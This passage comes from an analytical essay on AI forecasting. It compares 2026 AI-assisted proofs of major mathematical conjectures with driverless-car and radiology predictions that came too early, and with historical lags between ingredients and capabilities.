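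| Unit distance conjecture false | 20 May 2026 | OpenAI | Mathematicians | Others have built on it |
| Jacobian conjecture false in three or more dimensions | 20 July 2026 | Alpöge, with Claude Fable 5 | Direct calculation | Accepted; two dimensions open |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Lean, but the code differs from the paper | Probably correct; prize disputed |
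| Riemann hypothesis true | 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, with Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | Certified; not peer-reviewed |

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. Mathematicians had believed since 1946 that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, but an OpenAI model found better ones. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the method within a week to disprove another major conjecture. They almost certainly had to understand the proof to do this.

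The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that move points around in space. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a formula stretches space near each point. The conjecture says that if a formula built from polynomials has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude Fable 5 about it during the football World Cup final. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reprints the counterexample, which sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

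(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substituting the numbers. No formula can undo this, because it would have to send one point back to three places. The mathematician Terence Tao was among those who confirmed the result, which needed no Lean proof or long review.

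On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had solved ten open problems. One was whether there are non-sofic groups, which are groups that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. This had been open since 1999. Another result was the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI published complete Lean proofs of all ten.

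### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium problems, and by 2026 six remained unsolved. One of those six concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a sensible solution.

Astra had failed on the Millennium problems in August, when OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had spent little on each attempt and could spend far more, which it did a month later. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reprints a passage in which OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later the agents had a proof that singularities can occur, and Astra took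 another 17 hours to write it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

Mathematicians mostly believe the proof, but several quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the paper. In effect, the machine checked a different argument from the one people have been reading. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

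What OpenAI solved is also disputed. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* notes that the fluid breaks down while a smooth external force acts on it. Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof qualifies for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

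OpenAI published hundreds more results in October. Later that month it claimed progress on a third Millennium problem, Yang–Mills, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it. Forecasters shouldn't count the proof as a milestone until outsiders can check it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that every point where his zeta function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Hundreds of other results assume he was right.

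Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as the new Navier–Stokes result. He had worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, suggesting approaches that the model developed. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had written that statement before there was any proof they could tailor it to. Separate checkers then validated the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

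These checks are stronger than the ones on the Navier–Stokes proof, because there is only one argument and the statement was public beforehand. They are also a substitute for peer review. Nobody has read the whole proof, and Alpöge admits he does not understand all of it. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. By December it had not decided how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on AI.

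A human proof may have been close. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered it credible.

### Was there a proof overhang?

After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes his report that Fable solved five within 24 hours, working alone with a generic prompt and no internet access. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that people also got proofs that non-sofic groups exist from Fable and from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, using ordinary chat windows. thezvi concluded that there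 had been a "mathematical proofs overhang", meaning that the models could already prove these results but nobody had asked them to.

The critic Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had announced Astra's results without giving older models the same problems and budget as a control. The mathematician Elliot Glazer suspected that Astra was no great leap beyond Sol and that the ten results came from a concerted effort to find problems it could solve. Both were questioning how good Astra is, but the control Marcus described is more useful for estimating when such results became feasible.

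If Fable really solved the five problems without help, they were feasible when it became available, a few weeks before the World Cup final, so the overhang in these cases lasted at least a month or two. It may not have lasted much longer. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker form of one of the five results in 2016, had tried GPT-5.5 on that problem a month earlier and made little progress. But his one failure is weak evidence, since a longer or better-directed attempt might have succeeded.

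Knowing that a solution exists can contaminate such a test. It may reveal whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, which can halve the work, and a solution on the internet may contain the crucial idea. Alpöge guarded against both by using a generic prompt and no internet access. His report that Fable found essentially the same argument as Astra on only one of the problems is further evidence against such contamination. But he still knew from the list which problems could be solved. Astra had solved these ten out of a larger number, and OpenAI said only that it had tried other major problems without success.

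For that reason, five out of ten is not Fable's success rate on open problems. Suppose OpenAI had tried 500 problems. Fable's five successes would then be 1% of the total, and its success rate would be higher if it could solve any that Astra could not. A fair comparison would require running both models on all 500.

A team without the list could still have searched for solvable problems. OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. At that price, trying 500 problems would cost $100,000, or about $1 million if failed attempts cost ten times as much. A large laboratory can afford that, and Lean can reject false proofs cheaply. The five problems therefore seem to have been feasible for a determined team before August. A single mathematician with a chat window would probably have needed the list.

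Rumours had a similar effect on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both companies' models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's agents started work on the problem after word of a major result reached the company. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he had put into its coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Even if only the rumour leaked, it gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem that Astra had just failed to solve in a cheaper attempt. It is unclear whether the extra computing power or the stronger model made the difference, so the feasibility date could be anywhere from August to early September.

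The Riemann proof seems to have had almost no overhang. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude could not resolve the hypothesis and produced a lesser result. Alpöge's timeline starts with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October, along with a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and ends on 16 November. If he needed that idea, the hypothesis became provable only in October 2026, and the lag was about six weeks.

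### Why most forecasts were late

| Forecaster | Made in | Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contestants | 2021 | Half of MATH | About June 2025 | June 2022 |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Under 8% | July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16% | July 2025 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | July 2025 |
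| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | A major open problem | Median about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | Not stated | A major open problem by December 2027 | 7% | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | Another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% | November 2026 |
| Tao | October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | "Maybe 2050" | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | November 2026 |

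One event can't refute a forecast that gave it a low probability, but nearly all of these forecasts were wrong in the same direction. The longest gave a date 28 years too late. It is the median, as Todd reports it, from AI Impacts' survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, who estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

Forecasters may have gone wrong by judging difficulty by human standards. A problem that has been open for 87 years sounds very hard, but few people may have worked on it. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes an insider's joke that in his own field, AI had only beaten Dan, the one person who had seriously tried the problem in the past decade. Some problems also need existing techniques from another speciality, which gives an advantage to a model trained on every speciality. Yuen thought Astra's proof of his favourite conjecture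 used tricks that he didn't know but operator theorists probably did. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* (2026) quotes a 2017 forum post pointing out that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

Difficulty for humans was nevertheless quite a good predictor of the order in which AI solved problems. AI solved school contest problems first, then FrontierMath's exercises and lesser conjectures, then a Millennium problem, then the most famous problem of all. Martin Hairer, another leading mathematician, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall. Forecasters misjudged the timing, expecting decades between steps that took months.

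They may have expected this because they thought the hardest problems required new ideas that AI could not supply. Todd says he had assumed a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". Tao gave the clearest version of the argument in a March 2026 interview that Understanding AI quotes. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that somebody has to find a connection between two areas that seemed unrelated. He was denying premise 3 of the ingredient argument, that the existing parts will work together without any further discovery.

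Tao may well have been right about what the proof required. Alpöge says it combines an old argument that settles a simpler version of the hypothesis with tools from another part of number theory, in a way that astonished him. That sounds like a new connection, and Claude supplied much of it. Tao's forecast failed because he assumed that needing a discovery meant a long wait. When the capability being forecast is making discoveries, people are no longer the only possible source of a missing idea. Mathematicians are still working through the proof, so it is hard to say yet how new its ideas are.

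The other explanation is that forecasters expected progress to slow down. AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the new trend and the old one because he could not tell which would last. This explains his error on FrontierMath but not the survey's. Epoch AI estimates that its capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The Navier–Stokes result came 21 months after the survey. At the older pace, the same progress would have taken about 40 months, until spring 2028, assuming mathematical ability improves at the same rate as the index. That leaves 26 of the 28 years unexplained. The belief that AI could not make discoveries probably accounts for much of the rest, though many respondents may just have picked a distant year for a question they had never considered.

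In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, which was decades too early. People who collect failed forecasts after a surprise tend to overlook such cases and find forecasts that were too late. A few recent forecasters did well. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won with six weeks to spare. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, describes the bet and how forecasters reacted to the proof. Within a week, the probability on prediction markets that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium problem.

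## Driverless cars and radiology: capabilities that came later than forecast

Most forecasts about AI in mathematics gave dates that were too late. At the time of AlphaGo, people were predicting when AI would drive cars and read medical scans, and the best-known of those forecasts were too early. Those forecasters also pointed to ingredients that already existed.

### The ingredients for driverless cars by 2016

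In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert by itself. The best entry covered seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile course. In 2007 six finished the Urban Challenge, which required them to follow traffic rules among other moving cars on the streets of a former air base. Google hired several engineers from these contests and began its own project in 2009.

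By 2015 Google's cars had lidar, which maps the surroundings in three dimensions by timing reflected laser pulses. They also had detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the software mainly had to detect what moved or had changed. Deep networks could find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images. In October 2015 a Google car without a steering wheel or pedals drove a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Large companies were paying for the work, and General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in March 2016.

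Two months after that ride, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told Fortune magazine that "we have all the pieces". He said the remaining work was to refine them and make them function in a huge number of environments, and he expected complete autonomy in about two years. He was making nearly the whole ingredient argument, including the claim that the last step requires only more work.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
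|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | March 2015 | His son, then 11, would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Public driverless rides began in 2020, in one area |
| Musk | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Wrong |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye | July 2016 | Fully autonomous cars in series production by 2021 | Wrong |
| Ford | August 2016 | A mass-produced driverless taxi in service in 2021 | Wrong; Ford's driverless-car partner closed in 2022 |
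| Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Wrong |

Some engineers were more careful. In a talk in March 2016, Urmson said that published estimates ranged from three years to thirty, and that both ends of the range were partly right because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. The transport researcher Steven Shladover wrote in Scientific American that year that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. Urmson's second forecast has been the most accurate so far, probably because he said the date would depend on the place.

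### Driverless service in late 2026

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The service was open in 14 cities by 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier, according to figures it filed with the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

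Other American companies have had more trouble. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. In China, Baidu was running driverless taxis in Wuhan and other cities by 2024.

Waymo's cars still rely on people. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Hubbard puts this at about 4 times per 100 rides, but the cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles. If the help was spread evenly over all miles, staff helped on about 2% of passenger trips, which averaged 4.25 miles.

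The cars had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles that quarter, or 6.0 per million, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so this rate can't be compared with the crashes that human drivers report to the police. In a better comparison, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, Waymo's own researchers found about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect of human drivers on the same kinds of road. The study was peer-reviewed, but it comes from the company, and such crashes are so rare that the estimate is imprecise.

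### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a 2016 conference, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He was sure that "within 5 years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" because it would get much more experience, though he added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Data Skeptic identifies the conference as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, and the teaching site MRI Questions has the fullest wording of his remarks.

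The forecast range was therefore 2021 to 2026, although many retellings drop the second date. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling at the time. A doctor then training in radiology remembers, in The New Republic, that the late 2010s were full of articles about the end of the profession.

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in his forecast and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called the forecast "way early". He said he had not expected cheaper readings to lead to more scans, and had based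 his idea of the job on one former student, a radiologist who did not much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

### How well AI reads scans

The first part of Hinton's forecast seemed to come true within a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI. Knowable Magazine reports that three-quarters of them were for radiology.

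Most of these programs do one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest scan for a broken rib. About 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. A radiologist who wanted software to cover even a modest part of a day's work would have to switch between dozens of programs and know when to use each one.

Programs are also less accurate at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training images. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record information differently. Developers often do not test for this. Among the 2024 programs with a reported number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital.

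Larger models still have this problem. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, tested software that drafts whole chest X-ray reports and was trained on more than 5 million examples. At the company's centres, it found 62.6% of lung nodules. After further training on 150,000 of the company's scans, it found 80.8%, but with somewhat more false alarms.

People could have foreseen some of this in 2016 from radiology's earlier experience with mammogram software. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without. By 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

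A 2004 trial suggests one reason. Breast-screening specialists who had the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer. The programs' failure showed that good test results might not carry over to the clinic. But these programs were much cruder than CheXNet, so their failure did not prove that deep learning would fail too.

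### The number of radiologists

The number of radiologists has grown throughout Hinton's range. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses an American count that rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) gives 37,482 for 2023, counting those enrolled to treat Medicare patients, and reports a projection of 47,119 for 2055. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 38,306 for 2022. By that count, radiologists increased only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans in twelve years, so most of the growth just matched population growth. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models, went from about 260 radiologists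 in 2016 to over 400.

Britain has the most complete recent figures, because every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The health service had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists at the end of 2025, 4.3% more than a year earlier, and the college says the service needs another 2,313. Three-quarters of departments use AI. Among those that use it to help interpret images, 13% say it has reduced their workload, 15% say it has increased it and the rest report no change. One radiologist complained of having to check the software's readings of stroke scans, often concluding that they were wrong and then having to explain this in the report.

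### What a 99% success rate is worth

A system that makes the right decision 99% of the time looks almost finished. If it succeeds at each decision with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets through n decisions without an error is

P = pⁿ

Suppose a driverless car makes ten safety-critical decisions per mile, which is a guess. It then makes about 42 on an average Waymo ride of 4.25 miles. If it gets each decision right 99% of the time, the probability P of a ride without mistakes is 0.99⁴², or 66%, so it makes at least one mistake on about one ride in three.

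At ten decisions per mile, Waymo's rate of six collisions per million miles would be a failure rate of 0.00006%, about 17,000 times lower than 1%. A team that halves its failure rate every year needs fourteen years to close that gap, and its demonstrations look nearly perfect for most of that time. This calculation overstates the gap in one respect, because most wrong decisions do not end in a collision. If one in a hundred does, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 170, which takes between seven and eight years to close at the same pace.

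The limit is stricter for deaths. The US had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, according to its road safety agency. The 99% car would make 10 million mistakes over that distance, so to match human drivers, no more than about one in 8 million of its mistakes could be fatal.

Failures this rare are also hard to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, an April 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles by that October. Anyone forecasting full autonomy for 2018 could have done this calculation, which suggests that even if a car was already safe enough, it would have taken many years to demonstrate that.

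A far higher error rate is acceptable in radiology than in driving. Knowable Magazine gives human error rates of 3 to 5% for diagnostic images, so a program that is right 99% of the time about one disease compares well. But a complete reading needs many such answers. If it takes 50, each independently right 99% of the time, about 60% of healthy scans (0.99⁵⁰) will come through without a false alarm. To keep errors to 4% of scans, each answer would have to be right 99.92% of the time. That means cutting the error rate per answer by a factor of about twelve, a much smaller improvement than driving needs.

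Success rates quoted without their denominator can mislead. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes hospital executive David Lubarsky as saying that AI reads essentially negative scans of low-risk patients correctly 99.97% of the time. Taken literally, that figure measures only how often the software clears healthy people, so a program that called every scan normal would score 100%.

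### Rare situations, and no simulator to practise in

In practice, errors cluster in situations that the training data hardly covered, so they are not independent. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. American crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and had not been designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. In the Cruise accident, another car knocked a woman into the driverless car's path. The driverless car stopped and then pulled over, which is normally the safe thing to do, while the woman was underneath it.

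Mousa explains that radiology software developers usually leave blurred, dark or oddly angled images out of training sets, along with any that lack a clear diagnosis, so the software learns mostly from cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told her about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks in the image.

AlphaGo's makers did not have this difficulty, because Go's exact rules let the program generate unlimited practice games, each with a correct result. A driving simulator can produce many variations of situations its designers have thought of, but real people may not behave like the simulated ones. A computer also cannot generate a new patient and supply the true diagnosis. To establish a diagnosis, two or three experts have to agree on it or a laboratory has to examine tissue.

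In both fields, the missing ingredients were data on uncommon cases and a trustworthy feedback signal for them. Driving also lacked a quick way to prove that a car was safe, and radiology lacked a method for reading a whole image instead of answering one question about it. Hinton had expected radiology systems to get a lot of experience, and they did, but mostly of common diseases at a few hospitals.

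Automated systems can deal with some rare situations by declining to handle them. Waymo's cars and the medical program IDx-DR both became usable this way, by taking on less than forecasters had promised. Waymo's cars request remote help about 800 times as often as they collide with anything, so some situations that could have ended in accidents cause delays instead. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and is one of the few medical programs that the FDA allows to work without a doctor reading the image. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, requires two sharp pictures, and refers the patient to a specialist if the quality is poor.

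### Who pays for a mistake

A fault in a program can harm patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a careless doctor harms one patient at a time. The FDA therefore holds software that works alone to a much stricter standard than software that assists a doctor, and it requires a new approval if the maker retrains the program. Insurers are wary for the same reason. According to Mousa, standard malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports without coverage. IDx-DR's maker solved the problem by promising to pay for the program's errors, as long as the clinic follows the instructions.

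Waymo runs its own cars, so it didn't have to persuade a customer to accept the risk. It still had to satisfy regulators, and the Cruise case shows that a single accident can take a whole fleet off the road.

Gans points out that the insurers' worry is about a real risk, not just an obstacle created by rules. If nobody will insure a program because nobody knows how often it fails, the delay is partly a matter of capability.

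### A task and a job

Reading images is one part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. In the British census the figure is 48%, including time spent reading with trainees. Radiologists spend the rest of their time meeting about patients, advising other doctors, teaching and performing procedures.

The number of radiologists a country needs, compared with today, is roughly

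N = D × (1 − f × s)

where D is the demand for scans relative to today's, f is the share of working time spent reading and s is the share of reading time that software saves. If software took over all reading (s = 1), Britain would at first need 52% as many radiologists. But complex scans there have been increasing by 5.9% a year, and at that pace demand would restore the old number in about eleven years. With the American figure of 36%, it would take eight. The formula assumes that all the other work grows along with the number of scans, which may overstate it.

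Realistic savings are much smaller. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* claims that radiologists using its software worked 27% more efficiently on CT scans. If that means they read 27% more scans per hour, each scan takes 21% less time (s = 0.21). That would save 10% of a British radiologist's working time, and two years of growth in demand would use up the saving.

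Making scans cheaper to read can also increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

These averages don't show that some radiologists do almost nothing but read scans. About 10% of British consultant radiologists now work mainly for companies that read scans remotely, and their number has doubled in five years. Hinton's description of the profession fits them much better than it fits the average radiologist, and they would be the first to notice if software could read scans on its own.

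### Was only the deployment late?

People who defend these forecasts say that the capability arrived on time and that regulators, insurers and habit delayed its use. Testing this claim requires both the capability date, when a system could first do the task at a stated level, and the deployment date, when people could use it in everyday life or work.

| Level | Capability date | Deployment date | Was only deployment late? |
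|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides in one mapped area | 2017 to 2020 | 2020 near Phoenix; 14 cities by September 2026 | Partly |
| Driving wherever people drive | Not reached by late 2026 | None | No |
| Finding one condition in one kind of image, in a test | 2017 | Gradual, as an aid to doctors | Yes |
| Checking eye photographs for one disease without a doctor | 2018 | Limited | Yes |
| Reading common scans completely, as well as a radiologist | Claimed in 2026 | None | Not shown |

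For driving, the defence holds only at the first level. Waymo ran cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat from late 2017, three years before it opened them to everyone, and it needed permits and vehicles for each new city. But it was still improving the capability as it expanded. It first offered passengers freeway trips in November 2025, then suspended them for more than two months in 2026. Musk and the carmakers had forecast something closer to the second level, which has no capability date yet.

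Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists and made a separate prediction about what deep learning could do. AI Forecast Ledger marks his forecast as missed because the number of radiologists rose. That is a fair verdict on the advice, but the number of radiologists is weak evidence about the prediction. Gans also separates the two, and considers only the prediction to be within Hinton's expertise. A comment on the forum page *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposes a better test: by November 2026, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely if one ignores the legal requirement for a trained physician.

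Some hospital executives think AI can nearly replace radiologists. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him in order to disagree. The best evidence for his view comes from Mosaic, which had its software read 237,905 scans that radiologists had already interpreted. Panels of radiologists then judged a sample of the findings without knowing whether a person or the software had made them. For each of 50 conditions, the software found real cases that the original reports had missed, about 40% more on average. In early figures, its rate of serious errors was no higher than the radiologists'.

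Mosaic sells the software and ran the study itself. The reviewers looked only at scans where the software or the radiologist had flagged something, so the study didn't count cases that both missed. The models are still investigational, and radiologists check every draft. If independent tests at other hospitals confirm the figures, the capability date for common X-rays and CT scans will be about 2026, the far end of the range Hinton gave.

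## How long past capabilities took to follow their ingredients

Musk and Hinton pointed to ingredients that already existed, but had to guess how long the remaining work would take. A forecaster can do better than guess if earlier capabilities followed their ingredients at a regular interval. In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the dates for six famous advances. He suggested that a lack of data had mostly held AI back, while the methods were already published but unused.

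### Six advances and their dates

For each advance, Wissner-Gross picked one key algorithm and one key dataset. The table shows the years from the algorithm's publication, or the dataset's release, to the milestone.

| Advance | Key algorithm | Lag | Key dataset | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Recordings of newspaper articles and other texts, 1991 | 3 |
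| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout, a form of tree search, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 17 | Google's web and news pages, 2005 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mostly reference works and books, 2010 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet names objects in photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4 |
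| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | A software collection of over 50 games, 2013 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The averages match his figures of "about eighteen years" and "less than three years". He argued that if datasets were the limiting factor, building them on purpose could bring breakthroughs about ten times faster.

### Were the datasets the bottleneck?

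Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. In five of the six cases, the system used a variant of the listed algorithm, but he used the original algorithm's date. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, for example, but its lag runs from 1989. He often dated datasets by their latest version. He dated Watson's documents to their last update in 2010, although Wikipedia, one of the main sources, had been online since 2001. The Atari games date mostly from around 1980, and only the software that packaged them for researchers was new. Counting Watson's lag from 2001 and giving the Atari games a lag of 30 years raises the average dataset lag from 2.7 years to about 9. This adjustment goes too far, since Wikipedia was tiny in 2001, but it shows how much the result depends on the dating.

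Which algorithm to count from is just as debatable. *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019) traces many of the ideas behind modern neural networks to Schmidhuber's own laboratory in 1990 and 1991. For chess, counting from Shannon's 1949 design gives a lag of 48 years instead of 14.

A dataset that a team collects for its own project always has a short lag. Google gathered its translation pages in the year of the milestone, so the table lists a lag of zero, but we can't tell from this whether somebody could have gathered enough pages five years earlier. AlphaGo's 30 million self-play games were likewise a new dataset in 2015, but DeepMind could generate them only because it already had a good policy network.

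The table also leaves out hardware, which is a serious omission at least for chess, where the speed of the machine mattered far more than the collection of grandmaster games. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's estimate, from fields including chess, Go and physics simulation, that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as faster hardware. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, titled a slide "The History of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware" and noted on it that in one early network each adjustable number was a dial turned by a motor (LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*).

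Hardware dates are clear for only two of the six advances. The next table lists those two and adds AlphaGo and protein structure prediction. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences about as accurately as laboratory measurements.

| Advance | Algorithm lag | Dataset lag | Hardware lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 | 0, from its final chips |
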